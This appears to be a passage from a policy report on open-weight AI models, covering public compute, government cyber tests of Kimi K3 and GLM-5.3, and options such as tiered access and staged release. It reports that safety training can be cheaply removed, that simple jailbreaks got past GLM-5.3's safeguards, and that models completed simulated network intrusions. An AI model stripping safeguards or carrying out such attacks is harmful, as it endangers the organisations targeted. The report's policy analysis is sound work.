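Researchers without their own chips depend partly on public machines. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on government computers and on others that companies contribute. By mid-2025 the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computing, data or models. That count doesn't show how many teams the pilot turned away or how much computing each team got.

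In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about 5 per cent of what OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute for 2026.

Europe's largest public system, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year:

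24,000 ÷ 1,740,000 ≈ 1.4%

JUPITER also has to serve climate science, physics and medicine. It could not support a programme to train leading models, but it has plenty of capacity to run existing ones. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would be less than 0.3 per cent of the machine's total.

Short allocations are a more practical limit. When EuroHPC opened its fast-track access for companies in 2025, an applicant could get up to 50,000 chip-hours. On 64 chips, that lasts about 33 days:

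50,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 781 hours

This is enough for an experiment, but a hospital or city that wants to use the model every day needs permanent machines.

### Removing safeguards

Nobody can take back published weights, and users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of open-weight models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. Hundreds were copies of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had published in 2025 after extra safety tests.

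Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. A developer's safety tests are therefore weak evidence that the copies people use are safe, and nobody has to retest those copies.

GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August 2026, shows that an open model may have little protection even before anyone alters it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as the 56 by Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Glasswing's defenders had used.

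Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, points out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some reassurance, but attacks can take months to discover, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

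### Government tests of Kimi K3 and its successor

In July, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and was well behind the best closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5 by December. The table shows both sets of results.

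| Test | Open model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| July: full code execution on 41 flaws | Kimi K3: 0 | Leading US models: about 20 |
| July: average progress through a 32-step intrusion | Kimi K3: step 17 | Leading US models: step 28.5 |
| July: complete intrusions in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Strongest two: 6 and 7 |
| December: small corporate network, ten attempts | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 | Mythos 5: 2 |
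| December: harder version of that network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 | Mythos 5: 0 |
| December: AISI's hardest network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 | Mythos 5: 0 |

The July results have several caveats besides the closed models running without their outer safeguards. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route its designers had put there on purpose. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

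One success in ten is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest, but repeated attempts are becoming cheap. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused none of AISI's tasks.

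Three successes against two in ten attempts can't show that the open model is better. Mythos 5 also dates from June, and two newer OpenAI models have since completed the hardest network. Open models therefore still trail closed ones by about four to seven months, but the models anyone can download have become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

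A lag of that length gives defenders time to use closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar open ones, but this helps only if organisations install the repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They add that much of the near-term danger comes from how people deploy and contain models, whether open or closed. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were closed.

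### Whether restricting open weights could reduce safety

Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restrictions on open weights may move risks to places where nobody can see them. Supporters of open models add that restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers. Together, the argument runs:

1. Capable open models will stay available somewhere, whatever one government does.
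2. A restriction pushes some users towards unofficial copies, foreign hosts or a few closed services.
3. Unofficial and foreign use is harder to supervise, and closed services make more people depend on a few companies.
4. Attackers ignore the restriction, while defenders and researchers obey it.
5. A restriction without a supervised alternative can therefore make people less safe.

The claim about availability is true of models that are already public. It is less certain for future models, since only a few Chinese and American companies publish models near the frontier. If both governments persuaded their companies to stop, most of the world would have no new near-frontier model to download. If only the United States restricted publication, new Chinese models would still be available.

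Gomes argues that users would move, citing a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These cases show that people get around controls on things they want. But the survey concerned public AI services at work, so it is weak evidence of how many people would download a forbidden model.

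How much supervision a ban would sacrifice depends on how people use open models today. A host can monitor customers who run a model on its machines, and a ban might drive them to a host abroad that doesn't monitor them. But nobody supervises a company that runs the model on its own computers, so if it used an unofficial copy instead, that would hardly change what the authorities can see.

One risk of depending on a few suppliers, according to the July letter from Microsoft and other companies, is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Independent testers with access to the model could find some of these failures, but they would need the supplier's permission.

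The Hugging Face case supports the claim that defenders would lose more than attackers from a ban on open models. But attackers also gain from open models, and not all of them would get a banned one. A foreign intelligence service could still get it, but a less skilled criminal might give up if the large hosts removed it. Lambert argues in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* that an attacker also needs chips and supporting software. That barrier is real for Kimi K3 but lower for GLM-5.3, whose 320 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would fit on three 80-gigabyte chips.

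The argument is strongest against a ban on models that people have already downloaded, because a ban would mostly burden those who obey it. It is much weaker against a developer's decision to hold back a new model, since attackers have no copies to use yet.

### Withholding only the most capable models

*MAIAM* proposes tiered access, in which only frontier models would be kept on controlled servers for vetted organisations. Small models for learning would have open weights and allow anonymous use. More capable models for research and business would be open or available to registered users, with stricter checks for models with greater abilities. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assess each model on its abilities, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest result would determine its tier.

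The case for withholding the weights of the strongest models is that the risks of publication grow with capability, while most of the documented benefits don't depend on having the strongest models. A weak model without safeguards can do limited harm, so the benefits of publishing it outweigh the risk. As models improve, the worst possible misuse becomes more serious, and developers still lose all control of the weights once they publish them. The Singapore language model and the safety experiments that run on a laptop would be unaffected, and a hospital could keep using a model of moderate ability. The losses would fall mainly on cyber defenders outside the vetted group and on researchers who want to study the strongest models.

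A bigger difficulty is deciding where the top tier begins. If it covers the best few models at any time, a dangerous model becomes publishable once better ones exist, even though it is as dangerous as before. If it starts at a fixed level of ability, more models reach that level each year, and eventually one that runs on a laptop may too. A fixed threshold fits the safety argument better, but officials would have to raise it whenever defences improved, or it would come to restrict models that had become fairly safe.

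The other difficulty is that Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public. An American rule set at the level of Mythos 5 would stop an American company from publishing a model when anyone can get a comparable one from China. A rule set at the next level, such as the ability to complete AISI's hardest network, would still make sense if no open model can do so yet.

### Middle courses

Staged release has the most practical experience behind it. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company also opened a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses. Baptista and Chen report that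 Z.AI planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

The weaknesses that Fasano and colleagues found a month later suggest that the two-week delay did little to improve the safeguards. Limiting functions to verified users can't work for long either, once everyone has weights they can alter. The delay did give the partners a short head start, and a longer delay would extend it. In four months, major software makers could find and repair many flaws. But a developer that waits that long may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner.

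Checks at cloud hosts would apply to the largest models, since few people own the 64 suitable chips needed to run them. A host could verify customers, watch for signs of attacks and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. Gomes suggests pairing monitored cloud services with subsidies, so that poorer users have a reason to choose them. These checks would not affect a criminal running GLM-5.3 on their own three chips, and a hospital that can't share its data would need an exemption.

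Gomes would eventually like the chips themselves to record training runs in a form that others can verify, and to limit work that lacks such a record. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and governments could also use the new ones to watch lawful users.

Libraries, universities and public agencies could keep lawful copies of important open models, along with enough chips to run them. The copies are cheap to store, since Kimi K3's files fit on one large hard drive, and they add almost no risk because the weights are already public. Renting the chips to run Kimi K3 costs far more, about $1.7 million a year. Any restriction on foreign models could exempt these institutions so that researchers and defenders keep access. The copies would gradually fall behind newer models but would stay useful for translation, for records and for repeating old experiments.

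Several countries could share the machines. If 12 split the rent for Kimi K3, each would pay about $140,000 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooled regional capacity for states that can't afford their own, and Europe's planned gigafactories apply the idea on a much larger scale. The partners would have to agree whose work comes first and where confidential data may go. They would also still need American or Chinese chips, so sharing lowers their costs more than it reduces their dependence.

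Guaranteed access to closed models would help allies most with cyber defence, where the newest model matters and approved users can work without the usual refusals. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, because a government order can override a company's contract, as one did in June 2026. It could perhaps be a standing licence for named public bodies, with a notice period before any withdrawal, but a later administration could still cancel it. It also wouldn't help researchers who need the weights, or countries that the United States doesn't count as allies.
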